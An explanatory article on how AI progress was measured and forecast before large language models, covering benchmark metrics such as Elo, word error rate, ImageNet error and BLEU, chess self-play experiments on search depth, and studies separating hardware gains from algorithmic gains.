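# Forecasting AI Progress from Performance Trends Before Large Language Models

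## How AI progress was measured and projected

Forecasting AI progress from performance trends means recording how well successive systems do a task, fitting a curve to the results, and extending the curve to estimate when machines will match human performance. From the 1950s to about 2019, before large language models became their main subject, these forecasts used chess ratings, error rates in speech and image recognition, translation scores and logs from self-driving test cars.

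Each of these measures covered a single task. A chess program with a champion's rating could not transcribe a telephone call, and its rating was no evidence that its successors soon could. Some forecasters still used a projected date for one task to predict the arrival of general human-level AI, meaning a machine that can handle roughly the range of problems people handle. That inference requires assumptions beyond the scores themselves.

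### The four steps of a trend forecast

A forecaster chooses a measure, collects scores over time, fits a curve to them, and finds the date at which the curve crosses a human threshold. The last step is called extrapolation, which means extending a fitted trend beyond the data to predict a later value or date.

The measure usually comes from a benchmark, a fixed task and scoring method that lets researchers compare successive systems. Fixing the task also narrows what the forecast covers. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a survey of how fast algorithms improve, Grace (2013) warned that easily measured qualities may improve faster than vaguer ones, especially when developers use the measure to guide their work. For example, it is easier to track how well speech recognition works under set conditions than to track the range of conditions in which it works, which users care about.

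Assembling a consistent series is difficult because the people who keep the records change their methods. Grace found that the ratings of the top programs on one chess list all dropped by around 200 points at the start of 2012. The 2011 programs still existed, so the best available play could not have become worse, and she attributed the drop to a change in how the list calculated ratings. A forecaster who fitted a curve through that year without checking for such changes would have mistaken the drop for a decline in performance.

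"Human parity" here means that a machine matches the measured score of a specified group of people on a specified test. The choice of group or test can change the date of parity by years.

Many well-known predictions relied on expert judgement instead of measured trends. These include Herbert Simon's 1957 forecast of a computer chess champion within ten years and several dates offered by the mathematician I. J. Good. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) traced several of Good's statements to their original sources. In 1959 Good estimated that a really useful artificial brain was 20 years away, multiplied or divided by 1.5 (about 13 to 30 years), and called this "my own guess". In 1962 he guessed 1978 for an explosive development in science driven by machines, and by 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. Both the date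 and the wording of the target changed over time, and Good was open about guessing.

In 2003, the speech researcher Roger K. Moore published a forecast based on earlier studies of how transcription errors fell as a system learned from more hours of recorded speech. He extended the trend lines to zero errors, which they reached, according to Grace, somewhere between 600,000 and 10 million hours. That range is wide, and the hours still have to be converted into years. But critics can examine the data, object to the straight line, or question whether zero errors is a sensible target, whereas they can do little to test a guess except wait. The two kinds of prediction are not entirely distinct, because somebody has to choose the curve and the threshold, often by judgement.

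### The measures

**Elo ratings.** The Elo rating, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, is a scale of playing strength on which the difference between two players predicts their expected score. If the stronger player leads by D points, that player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

with a win counted as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Glickman and Doan (2025), in *The US Chess Rating system*, set out this formula for the American federation. For a lead of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so E is 1/1.56, or about 64%. A lead of 200 points gives 76% and a lead of 400 gives 91%. The international federation, FIDE (2023), uses a conversion table that has the same 64% at 100 points and comes out about one percentage point higher at 400. Players who score above expectation gain points and those who score below it lose them.

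On the Elo scale, only the difference between two ratings is meaningful, and only if a chain of games connects the two players. A program that has played only other programs has a rating relative to them, which is weak evidence of how it would do against people. FIDE also treats the rating difference for a perfect score as indeterminate and lists it as 800 points by convention. Once a program wins every game against humans, more games against them cannot show how much stronger it has become.

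**Word error rate.** Speech researchers compare a system's transcript with a reference transcript made by a person. They find the smallest number of changes that turns one into the other and divide by the length of the reference:

Word error rate = 100 × (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

The textbook chapter *Automatic Speech Recognition* calculates the word error rate for a 13-word telephone utterance in which the system transcribed "the portable phone upstairs" as "to portable form of stores". Across the whole utterance, the system made six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion, so the rate is 10/13, or 76.9%. Because inserted words count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%. Every word has equal weight, so omitting "Tuesday" raises the rate as much as omitting "of".

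The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that ran the main public tests, had to set many detailed scoring rules before it could count errors. NIST's *The 1997 Hub-5NE Evaluation Plan* (1997), which covered telephone conversations in languages other than English, treated all hesitation sounds as equivalent and excluded stretches where two people talked at once. NIST acknowledged that the reference transcripts would contain some outright errors, but judged that several independent human transcripts were not worth their cost while machines made so many mistakes. That was reasonable in 1997, but it becomes a problem when a system's error rate approaches the transcribers' own, because some of the errors counted against the system may then be mistakes in the reference transcripts.

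In image classification, the **top-5 error** is the share of images for which the correct label is not among a system's five guesses. A system whose five guesses all miss on 10 of 200 photographs has a top-5 error of 5%. The measure became standard through the ImageNet challenge, an annual contest begun in 2010 in which systems sorted photographs into 1,000 categories.

The contest also shows how much a human threshold can depend on who takes the test and how their answers are scored. Russakovsky and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, had people take the test after learning a large part of the category list. One annotator had an error rate of 5.1%, and another about 12.0%. GoogLeNet, the leading program that year, did worse than the first person (6.8% on that person's images) and much better than the second (5.8% on the second person's images). The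 team also estimated an "optimistic" human error rate of 2.4% by using 204 images that both people had labelled and counting an answer as correct if either person had it right. Later writers mostly quoted the figure of about 5%, which came from one diligent person labelling 1,500 images.

**BLEU.** Translation has no single right answer, so a count of wrong words does not work. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU* (2002), proposed scoring a machine translation by the word sequences it shares with one or more human reference translations. The calculation runs over sequences of one, two, three and four words. For each length, the program finds the proportion of the machine's sequences that also occur in a reference, and it gives no credit for a word repeated more often than in any one reference. Without that last rule the output "the the the the the the the" would score 7 out of 7 against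 "The cat is on the mat". With it, the score is 2 out of 7. In outline:

BLEU = brevity penalty × geometric mean of the four proportions

The penalty stops a system from scoring well by producing only a few safe words. It is 1 for output longer than the references and e^(1−r/c) otherwise, where c is the output's length and r is the length of the closest references. Output nine-tenths as long as the references loses about 10% of its score.

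BLEU runs from 0 to 1, but 1 is not the human level. In the original experiment, a professional-quality human translation scored 0.3468 against four references and 0.2571 against two, because with fewer references there were fewer acceptable wordings to match. The three commercial systems in the same test scored between 0.05 and 0.09 against two references. A BLEU score should therefore be reported with its test set and number of references, and a forecaster cannot draw a single human-level line across a chart of scores from different tests.

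A disengagement occurs when a test vehicle's automated driving is switched off or a human takes over. **Disengagements per mile** is the number of disengagements divided by the miles driven in automated mode. The measure became prominent because a rule in the California Code of Regulations, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, required companies to report each year the miles they had driven and every disengagement that followed a detected failure or that safety required.

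The self-driving company Waymo (2019) reported 0.09 disengagements per 1,000 miles for 2018, or one every 11,017 miles, compared with one every 5,595 miles the year before. Its California mileage more than tripled, from 352,000 to 1.2 million, so the number of disengagements rose from roughly 63 to roughly 109. Waymo added that it deliberately sought out difficult places to drive, which raises the rate for reasons unrelated to the quality of the software. The measure also has no natural human threshold, since an ordinary car has no self-driving system to disengage.

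California has since dropped disengagement reporting. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles wrote in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that such reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". According to Inside Global Tech, the department finalised new rules on April 28, 2026. These instead require reports of takeovers that follow a malfunction serious enough to stop the system driving reliably.

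### How the choice of scale changes the trend

Whether progress appears to be slowing depends heavily on the units. Grace's example is a chess program that becomes faster. Each doubling of speed doubles the number of positions it examines and raises its Elo rating by a roughly fixed number of points, while its search depth grows only logarithmically with speed. After ten doublings, the program examines about 1,024 times as many positions. If searching one level deeper, meaning one more move by one player, takes a sixfold gain in speed, an estimate Grace cites, those ten doublings add fewer than four levels. The same program would therefore appear to improve at an accelerating rate on a chart of positions and only slowly on a chart of depth.

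Percentages have a similar effect. Grace pointed out that machine translation's percentage accuracy seemed to be improving more slowly, but that a point gained at around 90% arguably helps users more than a point gained at around 30%. Going from 90% to 91% removes a tenth of the remaining errors, compared with one in seventy when going from 30% to 31%.

Progress on ImageNet slowed much less in proportional terms than in percentage points. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists the winning top-5 errors as 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017. In proportional terms, the error fell by 42% between 2010 and 2012 and by 37% between 2015 and 2017, so progress barely slowed. In percentage points, the drop shrank about ninefold, from 11.8 to 1.3.

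This matters for dates, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on another. Suppose a forecaster had only the 2010 and 2012 results. A straight line through the percentages falls by 5.9 points a year. A curve that removes a constant proportion of the errors falls by about 24% a year. The two fit the data equally well (any two points would allow that), and they cross the human thresholds in different years:

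| Human threshold | Straight line | Constant proportion | Machine result below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.0%, second annotator | 2013 | 2013 | by 2014 |
| 5.1%, first annotator | 2014 | 2016 | 2015 |
| 2.4%, both annotators combined | 2014 | 2019 | by 2017 |

This exercise relies on hindsight, since the human figures appeared only in 2014, and two points are too few for a forecast. But it shows how much the forecast depends on choices that can't be settled from the data. On the constant-proportion curve, the choice of human threshold alone moves the date by six years. The straight line is worse, because it reaches zero errors before the end of 2014 and then goes negative.

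No scale is correct for every purpose. Grace advised asking what one cares about and, to judge whether self-improving software would accelerate, measuring outputs in the same units as inputs. For forecasting human parity, the practical choice is the scale that has given the steadiest trend over a long period, though a steady trend can still break. A benchmark with a maximum score reaches saturation when systems score so close to that maximum that it no longer separates them. After that, a flat trend reflects the limits of the test more than the progress of the technology. The ImageNet organisers retired their classification contest in 2017, when the winning error was 2.25%.

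### From one task to general intelligence

The first generation of AI scientists believed that great chess playing held the core of human intellectual behaviour, according to a 1983 history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck that Muehlhauser quotes. They thought a few principles lay behind all intelligent activity, and that researchers could isolate these principles in chess as easily as anywhere else and then apply them to other work. If they were right, a chess rating would track progress towards general intelligence, and the year a machine first became champion would be a fair estimate of when machines could do much else. The same history noted an obvious objection, that many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional and many brilliant people play mediocre chess.

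Researchers who later passed a human threshold tended to be more careful in their claims. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported a top-5 error of 4.94% on ImageNet, which its authors believed was the first published result better than the human error of 5.1%. They added that this did not show that machine vision was better than human vision at recognising objects in general. Many of the human errors came from missing fine distinctions between categories, which included 120 kinds of dog, or from not knowing that a category was available.

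## Experiments on chess search speed and playing strength

Chess programs gained rating points both because computers became faster and because programmers wrote better software. A forecaster who expects hardware to keep improving at a known rate therefore needs to know how much strength speed adds on its own. Gillogly and Newborn independently plotted the strength of chess programs against computing power in 1978, the earliest such attempts according to *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000). But the programs on such a chart differ in more than speed, so part of the slope may come from better software.

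### The self-play design

Chess programs of the period tried each legal move, then each reply, and so on to a chosen depth, and scored the positions they reached with a formula called the evaluation function. Programmers count this depth in plies, where a ply is one move by one player. In a self-play match, two copies of a program use the same evaluation function and rules, but one copy searches a ply deeper or has twice as much time. Apart from chance, only the extra computation can explain a difference in their results.

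Turning the Elo formula around converts a match score into a rating difference. If the deeper copy scores a share E of the points, its lead is

D = 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E))

A score of 75% gives a lead of 191 points, and 80% gives 241.

### Thompson's Belle experiments

Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, pioneered the method with Belle, then the world computer chess champion. In his first experiment, published in 1982, copies of Belle whose search depths differed by one ply played 20-game matches, at depths from 3 to 8 plies. The three-ply copy scored 4 out of 20 against the four-ply copy, which scored 5.5 out of 20 against the five-ply copy. Those scores correspond to leads of 241 and 168 rating points for the deeper side. Over all 100 games, the average gain was 246 rating points per ply.

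Thompson and Joe Condon then ran a round-robin among copies searching 4 to 9 plies, again in 20-game matches. Over the 300 games, each extra ply added an average of 217 points. They noted that ratings grew more slowly at the greater depths than the earlier pattern predicted, and left any major conclusions to the reader. Grace, drawing on a 1991 book by Levy and Newborn, puts the gain at around 200 points a ply between 1,400 and 2,000 Elo, with smaller gains above 2,000. The best programs of 1980 were rated about 2,000, so a forecaster at the time would have had to extrapolate into the range where gains were smaller.

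Twenty games are too few to establish the slope or the flattening. By the standard-error formula that Heinz uses, a 75% score over 20 games has a 95% range of about 56% to 94%, which corresponds to an advantage of roughly 40 to 480 Elo points. In the newsgroup thread *Suggested chess experiment*, Arsenault (1999) proposed a similar test and guessed that 16 games a match would give 95% confidence. Heinz replied that it takes about 500 games to measure a difference of 70 points, and about 1,000 to measure one of 40 to 50 points.

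### From plies to doublings

Hardware forecasts are given in doublings of speed, so the gain per ply has to be converted to a gain per doubling. A typical chess position has around 35 legal moves, so a program that examined every line would do about 35 times as much work for each extra ply. Programs avoid most of this work with alpha-beta pruning. Once a program finds a reply that makes a move worse than an alternative it already has, it stops examining that move, because it will reject the move whatever the other replies are. Pruning doesn't change which move the program chooses and, at best, cuts the work to about its square root. The square root of 35 is about 5.9, close to Levy and Newborn's estimate that searching one more ply takes six times the speed.

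A sixfold increase is about 2.6 doublings (log₂ 6). A gain of 250 points per ply is therefore about 97 points per doubling, and 200 per ply is about 77. Newborn had separately suggested 100 points per doubling.

Suppose a forecaster in 1980 wanted to know when a program rated 2,000 would reach 2,800, roughly the strength of the best human players in later decades. If hardware speed doubled every 18 months and the program stayed the same, the answers would be:

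| Elo points per doubling | Doublings for 800 points | Increase in speed | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 256 times | 12 |
| 77.4 | 10.3 | about 1,300 times | 15.5 |
| 50 | 16 | about 65,500 times | 24 |

The 50-point row allows for flattening. These estimates give 1992, 1995 and 2004, a range that includes 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. But the range spans 12 years, and the forecaster could not have determined which row to use from a set of 20-game matches.

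Thompson made a similar extrapolation. In a 2005 oral history, he recalled that each doubling of speed added a hundred rating points. He also recalled calculations from the early 1980s, which he called "really fake-y", that put world-championship strength at a search depth of 12 or 13 plies. Belle searched about 8. If each extra ply requires six times the speed, four or five more plies take 10 to 13 doublings, or 15 to 19 years at about 18 months per doubling. That would put a program at world-championship strength around 2000. Thompson also said that the curve was bound to level off, but that the data from that era could not show where.

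### Larger experiments and diminishing returns

Other programmers repeated the test over the next two decades. Heinz collected their results, to which the table adds his own:

| Published | Program | What varied | Games per match | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Belle | 3 to 8 plies | 20 | 246 per ply |
| 1983 | Belle | 4 to 9 plies | 20 | 217 per ply |
| 1988 | TechMate | search time | 32 to 1,367 | 156 per doubling |
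| 1990 | Hitech | 4 to 9 plies | 16 | 195 per ply |
| 1990 | Lotech | 4 to 9 plies | 16 | 232 per ply |
| 1994 | Zugzwang | search speed | 50 | 109 per doubling |
| 1996 | Phoenix | 3 to 9 plies | 20 | 228 per ply |
| 1997 | The Turk | 3 to 9 plies | 80 | about 200 per ply |
| 2000 | Fritz 6 | 5 to 12 plies | 1,050 to 3,000 | 159 falling to 84 per ply |

Until 2000 the averages looked stable, and several programs showed no flattening. Copies of The Turk that searched deeper even won by larger margins from 6 plies onwards. This puzzled researchers, because a program that plays nearly perfectly cannot keep gaining 200 points per ply.

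Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997), in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, observed that each extra ply helped less in Othello and checkers. They argued that the same was true of chess, but that match scores hid it because the programs made frequent errors and self-play games were unusually long. In a long game between error-prone players, the shallower copy has many chances to make a losing mistake, so the deeper copy can keep winning matches even if its advantage on each move is shrinking. For this reason, Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997), in *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, called the straight-line results for chess misleading. Heinz accepted the goal but doubted that the evidence would survive rigorous statistical testing.

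His own experiment was large enough to settle the question for one program. Fritz 6, a leading commercial program, played 14,650 games against copies of itself, with one side searching one ply deeper than the other. Heinz first ran 2,500 games between identical copies to check that the opening positions were fair, and White scored a normal 51.4%. In the main matches, the lead from one extra ply was 159 points at 6 plies against 5, and 169 at 7 against 6. It then fell with each further ply, to 137, 118, 112, 101 and finally 84 points at 12 plies against 11. Heinz concluded with 95% confidence that an extra ply added less at greater depths than at shallow ones. An enlarged version with 3,000 games in every match gave the same result.

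Later programs show the same decline. In a forum thread, *Elo Increase per Doubling*, Adam Hair reported matches in which each copy of Houdini 1.03a played about 3,650 games. The gain from searching one ply deeper fell from 163 Elo points between 8 and 9 plies to 56 between 15 and 16. For the older Fruit 2.1, it fell from 205 points between 4 and 5 plies to 95 between 11 and 12.

One objection to calling this "diminishing returns" is that search depths should be compared in proportion. According to a remark reproduced in Chess Programming Wiki's *Depth*, the fair comparison for 6 plies against 5 is 12 against 10. By that standard, Fritz 6's returns might not have diminished at all, since its last two steps add up to 185 points, more than the 159 for 6 against 5. But the standard is too generous for a hardware forecast. If each ply multiplies the work by six, two plies multiply it by 36, and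 a computer fast enough for two takes twice as many years to arrive as a computer fast enough for one.

### Results measured in doublings

The sixfold conversion also became outdated. Newer programs discard unpromising lines much more aggressively than Belle did, so they sometimes miss a good move but need far less time for each extra ply. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, Ed Schröder estimated that an extra ply in his program ProDeo took only about twice the time. In the forum thread, the programmer Don Dailey put the figure for most strong programs at two or less. If so, Houdini's gain of 56 points from its last ply amounts to at least 56 points per doubling of time, compared with 22 under Belle's conversion. Thompson's arithmetic therefore cannot be applied directly to the falling gain per ply in newer programs, and it is safer to vary time or speed directly.

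Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, measured how the rating of Stockfish 8, one of the strongest chess programs of the late 2010s, fell as its thinking time was reduced. He started from a rating of 3,302, which the program had earned while examining about 17.5 million positions a move. He then played it against a copy with half the time, and continued halving the time for a total of 12 halvings. The first halving lowered the rating by 14 points, and the next three lowered it by 20, 28 and 35. The last three lowered it by 277, 201 and 335. After the final halving, the program examined about 4,300 positions a move and had an estimated rating of 1,903.

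Across the whole range, a doubling was worth 117 points on average, not far from Newborn's old figure, but almost none of the individual steps were close to that average. The losses were also uneven, with one of 175 points between losses of 53 and 86. Hippke played 100 games for the first comparison and raised the number to 1,000 for the second half of the series. A hundred games are too few to distinguish a 14-point loss from a loss of zero or 40, so the exact value at the top of the range is doubtful. But the first four halvings together reduced playing strength by 97 points and the last four by 899, a difference much too large to be chance.

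In a similar series for Houdini 3, the gains declined more smoothly, from 303 points for the first doubling, at around 2,000 positions a move, to 79 for the last, from 2 million to 4 million. Stockfish 8 gained only 28 points between 2 million and 4 million positions a move.

rebel13.nl's *Experiments*, from about 2018, gives Schröder's results for the next version, Stockfish 9. With 15 seconds for 40 moves, doubling the time added 109 points. The gain fell to 66 at two minutes and to between 45 and 52 at five minutes or more. Schröder was impressed that it was still so large, because in the late 1990s people had expected programs at 14 plies to produce mostly draws.

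### The same pattern in Go

Go programs of the late 2000s searched differently. They played out many simulated games from the current position to the end, partly at random, and favoured moves that led to wins. The number of playouts per move is a good measure of the computation used. Grace reports an experiment by Baudiš and Gailly, published in 2011, that varied the number of playouts for the program Pachi and measured its rating against another Go program. Each doubling of playouts added fewer rating points than the one before.

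A 2008 project compared MoGo, then a leading program, with the much weaker FatMan. The experimenters made them about equal at the start by allowing MoGo 64 playouts and FatMan 1,024, then doubled the computation repeatedly. Both gained around 100 points per doubling, though the gain shrank with further doublings. In the middle of the range, a program beat a copy of itself with half the computing power about 65% of the time.

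These numbers closely resemble Belle's, although the game and the search method were different. But a similar gain per doubling does not mean that programs in the two games would match a champion at the same time. In both games, that also depends on the software and on how far below the champion the program starts. MoGo played as well as FatMan with a sixteenth of the playouts, a difference of four doublings that came entirely from the software.

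### Whether self-play exaggerates the gain

In self-play, both copies of a program evaluate positions the same way, but one searches slightly deeper. Other opponents have different strengths, and extra depth may help less against them. If so, self-play overstates the rating gain a forecaster should expect in ordinary competition.

Evidence from rating lists is consistent with this. In 2008 the Swedish list of chess programs moved to computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a newer operating system, and the average rating rose by 120 points. After subtracting estimates for the cores and the operating system, Grace attributed 0 to 30 points to the doubling of processor speed, far below Belle's 77 to 97. But these programs were also much stronger than Belle, so diminishing returns could explain the low figure without any inflation from self-play. Pachi's gains also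 shrank against an unrelated opponent, so self-play cannot be the only cause of the flattening.

Levy and Newborn offered historical support for the larger number. Between 1978 and 1989, each ply that the best programs gained from faster hardware coincided with a rise of about 200 points in their ratings. Grace found this implausible because it would mean that better software contributed almost nothing during those 11 years. The top programs were also above 2,000 Elo for most of this period, where Thompson's results would predict a smaller gain.

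### Draws at the top of the scale

Strong players draw more often, and draws pull a match score towards 50%. In the Fritz 6 experiment, the deeper copy lost about 11% of its games throughout, but its wins fell from 56.2% to 35.7% as draws rose from 30.5% to 52.4%.

Leaving out the draws gives a rough idea of their effect. The deeper copy won 4.2 games for every loss at 6 plies against 5, and 3.0 at 12 against 11. The Elo formula converts these ratios to advantages of 250 and 191 points, a decline of about a quarter. With draws counted, the advantage fell by almost half, so draws account for much of the flattening but not all. They are also a real limit on what a faster program can achieve, because a better position earns no extra rating points if the game is drawn.

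The limit tightens as programs improve. In game collections on rebel13.nl, draws made up about 44% of computer games at the 2,800 level and 67% at the 3,400 level. With ten times the thinking time, the share at 3,400 was about 85%, although that collection held only 203 games. At this level, a program may therefore play considerably better moves than another but have only a slightly higher Elo rating.

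### Differences between programs

The value of speed also depends on the program and the position. Guid and Bratko tested three programs on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and found that diminishing returns varied with the quality of the program's evaluation function and with how favourable the position was.

Hitech's developers tested the trade-off between knowledge and speed by playing it against Lotech, a simplified version that assessed material, central placement of pieces and pawn structure but ignored king safety and other finer points. In the results that Robert Hyatt posted to Arsenault's thread, Lotech searching 9 plies scored 9.5 out of 16 against Hitech searching 6. Hitech's extra knowledge was thus worth nearly three plies. If each ply takes six times as much computing, searching three more would require a computer about 200 times as fast. The estimate is loose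 because it rests on only 16 games, but even two plies would require a computer 36 times as fast.

The same extra thinking time also affects programs' ratings differently when they play a mix of opponents. rebel13.nl compared two rating lists, one with five times as much thinking time for every program as the other. Alfil 15.4 was rated 122 points higher on the slower list, while Shredder 13 was rated 31 points lower. A slope measured on one program therefore may not hold for another, even in the same year.

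### What the slope can predict

Forecasts are most accurate close to the measured range. In another forum thread, *Diminishing returns of increasing search depth*, a contributor signing as Kai estimated that doubling the time added around 70 points, and predicted that it would add 50 in 2017. The Stockfish 9 results at longer time controls, between 45 and 52 points, are close to this prediction. At 15 seconds for 40 moves, the prediction would have been wrong by a factor of two, so such a forecast needs to specify the conditions of play.

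Predicting when machines will reach a distant rating is harder. Stockfish 8 climbed from 1,903 to 2,802 in only four doublings, or six years of hardware progress at the rate assumed above. The Belle figures implied at least 12 years for a slightly shorter climb. Stockfish then needed eight more doublings to gain the next 500 points. Ratings from different periods and lists are not strictly comparable, but the example shows that forecasts assuming a fixed number of points per doubling can be badly wrong when the program or the starting rating changes.

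Hippke used the experiment to estimate how long suitable hardware had existed before software could exploit it. He matched the number of positions Stockfish 8 needed to the speeds of home computers from different years. By this estimate, Stockfish 8 would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, the champion Deep Blue beat, on a home computer from 1997. The programs people actually ran on home computers reached that level only around 2006, so he put the gap at about ten years. An earlier version of the estimate, which used general measures of processor speed instead of Stockfish's own speed, gave about 15 years.

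A forecast based on Belle's slope could not have anticipated this, because it held the software fixed. The ten-year figure is approximate too. Hippke had to rebuild Stockfish for older processors, and he allowed that the speeds he matched to each year could be off by a factor of a few. If speed doubled every 18 months, a threefold error would shift the date by more than two years. He also noted that programmers could probably have adapted Stockfish to run faster on the old machines, which would make the gap longer.

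## Studies that separate faster hardware from better algorithms

Self-play experiments measure how much better a fixed program plays when it runs faster. A forecaster also needs to know how fast programs improve, because hardware progress and algorithmic progress may not continue at the same rate. Hardware progress here means improvement from more or faster computation with the program unchanged, and algorithmic progress means improvement from a better program with the computation unchanged.

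### Three methods

The most direct method is to run old and new programs on the same machine, so that any difference in performance comes from the programs. This requires old software that still works and test problems that the old programs can solve but that aren't trivial for the new ones.

Often the only surviving evidence is a record of past results, achieved on the computers of the time. Researchers can then estimate how much of the improvement should have come from faster hardware, subtract it from the total, and credit the rest to software. Any error in the hardware estimate produces an error of the same size in the software estimate.

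Researchers can also choose a fixed result, such as a given accuracy on a benchmark, and count the operations that successive programs need to reach it. Counting operations instead of seconds removes the effect of the machine's speed. But the count can begin only with the first program to reach that result, so it leaves out the earlier work that made the result possible.

### Grace's survey of six areas

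Grace relied mainly on same-machine tests and subtraction. Her six areas, with chess and Go counted together as game playing, gave these results:

| Task | Pace of improvement | Part due to algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | 19% less time a year on repeated problems | nearly all (similar machines) |
| Chess | about 50 Elo points a year | about half |
| Go | about one stone a year | about half |
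| Factoring | 5.5 digits a year | unknown |
| Physics simulation | exponential | about half |
| Mixed integer programming | speed doubled every year | all (same machine) |
| Machine learning | shrinking gains in percentage accuracy | no estimate |

SAT solvers work out whether any assignment of true and false to the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. Their developers hold regular competitions and publish the time each solver takes on each problem. Grace compared the best times on 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in two consecutive competitions between 2007 and 2011. On average, a problem took 35% less time after two years, or 19% less per year. Computers that double in speed every two years cut running times by 29% a year, so the solvers' speed doubled about 60% as often as that of hardware. Times fell most on hard problems, by 24% a year for those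 that had first taken over 100 seconds, compared with 9% for those that had taken under a second. In her summary, Grace gives a lower range for SAT solvers, 5 to 15% a year, which would put them below half the pace of hardware.

Strength in Go is measured in stones, the handicap pieces that the weaker player places on the board before the game starts. Grace found that doubling a Go program's computation added enough strength for hardware to explain about half of the programs' improvement over time. This estimate is rough because the programs on the main Go server ran on whatever computers their owners chose, often more powerful ones for important tournaments.

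Grace could not reliably subtract the effect of extra computing time from progress in factoring. Since the 1970s, the largest number that researchers had split into its prime factors had grown from about 20 digits to 222. But the computing time used to set the records had also risen about 10,000-fold since 1990, and Grace had no good estimate of how many digits that extra time would have added by itself.

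The physics evidence came from a 2004 report that argued for more support for large simulations. In its chart of magnetic fusion simulations, better methods contributed about as much as better hardware. For simulations of model spin systems, the report credited faster computers with a 1,000-fold gain between 1970 and 1995 and better algorithms with a further ten-million-fold gain.

Grace could describe the trend in machine learning but could not separate the effects of faster hardware from those of better algorithms. Programs that parse sentences, or work out their grammatical structure, were 60 to 77% accurate in 1989 and 90% accurate in 1992, but only 93.2% accurate in 2008.

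She concluded that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware, which means algorithms supplied between a third and a half of total progress. The range is a judgement across the areas, not a calculated average. Mixed integer programming lies well above it, and two of the seven tasks have no split between hardware and algorithms. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017), a summary page from a group that studies AI timelines, repeated the range "with low confidence" and noted that machine learning seemed to have sped up since 2013.

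Grace also warned that many of her estimates were probably optimistic, because people tend to write about problems where progress has been fast. Some have a reason to do so, like the physicists who wanted support for their simulations. She trusted competitions more because their organisers choose the problems before they know the results.

Her SAT data include an example of each kind. João Marques-Silva, a SAT researcher, had picked a set of problems to illustrate how fast solvers were improving. One took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, a speedup of about 180,000 times (it is unclear on what hardware). That is much faster improvement than the competitions' 19% a year. Even his list included a problem, c6288, that no solver, including one from 2008, finished within the time limit.

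### How much of the chess gain came from hardware

From 1985 to 2007, the top rating on the Swedish list of chess programs rose by about 50 Elo points a year, or 1,100 points in total. If computers doubled in speed every two years, their speed doubled 11 times in that period. Grace cites a figure of 60 Elo points per doubling from chess forums. At 50 to 60 points per doubling, hardware explains 550 to 660 of the 1,100 points, or 50% to 60% of the gain. At 100 points per doubling, the figure Newborn had suggested, hardware explains all 1,100.

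The assumed doubling time matters too:

| Elo points per doubling | Hardware's share, doubling every 2 years | Hardware's share, doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 40% |
| 50 | 50% | 67% |
| 60 | 60% | 80% |
| 100 | 100% | 133% |

A share above 100% would mean the programs had become worse. No single row can be right for the whole period, because a doubling added fewer points as programs became stronger.

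Comparisons of chess programs on the same machine make it hard to believe that either hardware or software accounts for all the progress. Rybka 1.1 was the best program of 2006, and a later version, Rybka 4.1, was about 200 points stronger on equal hardware. Grace took this as further evidence that hardware didn't produce all the earlier gains. The comparison supports the view that software contributed a substantial share, but it doesn't establish that the share was half.

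### Integer programming solvers

Mixed integer programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks to send. Old versions of commercial software for this still run, so they can be compared with newer ones on the same machine. Robert Bixby, who headed the company behind the solver Gurobi, tested versions of an older solver, CPLEX, released between 1991 and 2007. He used 1,852 real problems, after removing duplicates and many that were too easy or too hard.

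Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, plotted a longer series of Bixby's results, covering 21 years of the solvers CPLEX and Gurobi. The solvers' speed doubled every 13 months, a gain of about 700,000 times over the whole period, compared with about 1,500 times from Moore's law, the regular doubling in the number of components on a chip. They noted that Bixby had a commercial incentive to show large gains. But he stopped each run at 30,000 seconds, which made the early solvers look better than they were.

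The ratio of algorithmic to hardware progress still depends on how hardware is measured. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) gives a software speedup of 780,000 times from 1991 to 2015, similar to Hernandez and Brown's figure, but puts the hardware speedup from 1993 to 2015 at 570,000 times. This makes the software speedup only 1.4 times the hardware speedup, compared with more than 400 times on Hernandez and Brown's figures. Almost all of the difference comes from the hardware estimates.

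The steady average also hides jumps in speed. Bixby's chart, reproduced in *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), shows one version that was almost ten times as fast as the previous one. Its programmers had added cutting planes, extra constraints that rule out fractional answers without ruling out any whole-number ones. The label on the chart is "Mining Theoretical Backlog", since much of the mathematics already existed. A forecaster who dated this progress by the software's release would have placed it well after the ideas behind it.

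*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites work by Koch and colleagues (2022), among others, for total speedups of between 1,000 and a million times since the early 2000s, from algorithms and hardware combined.

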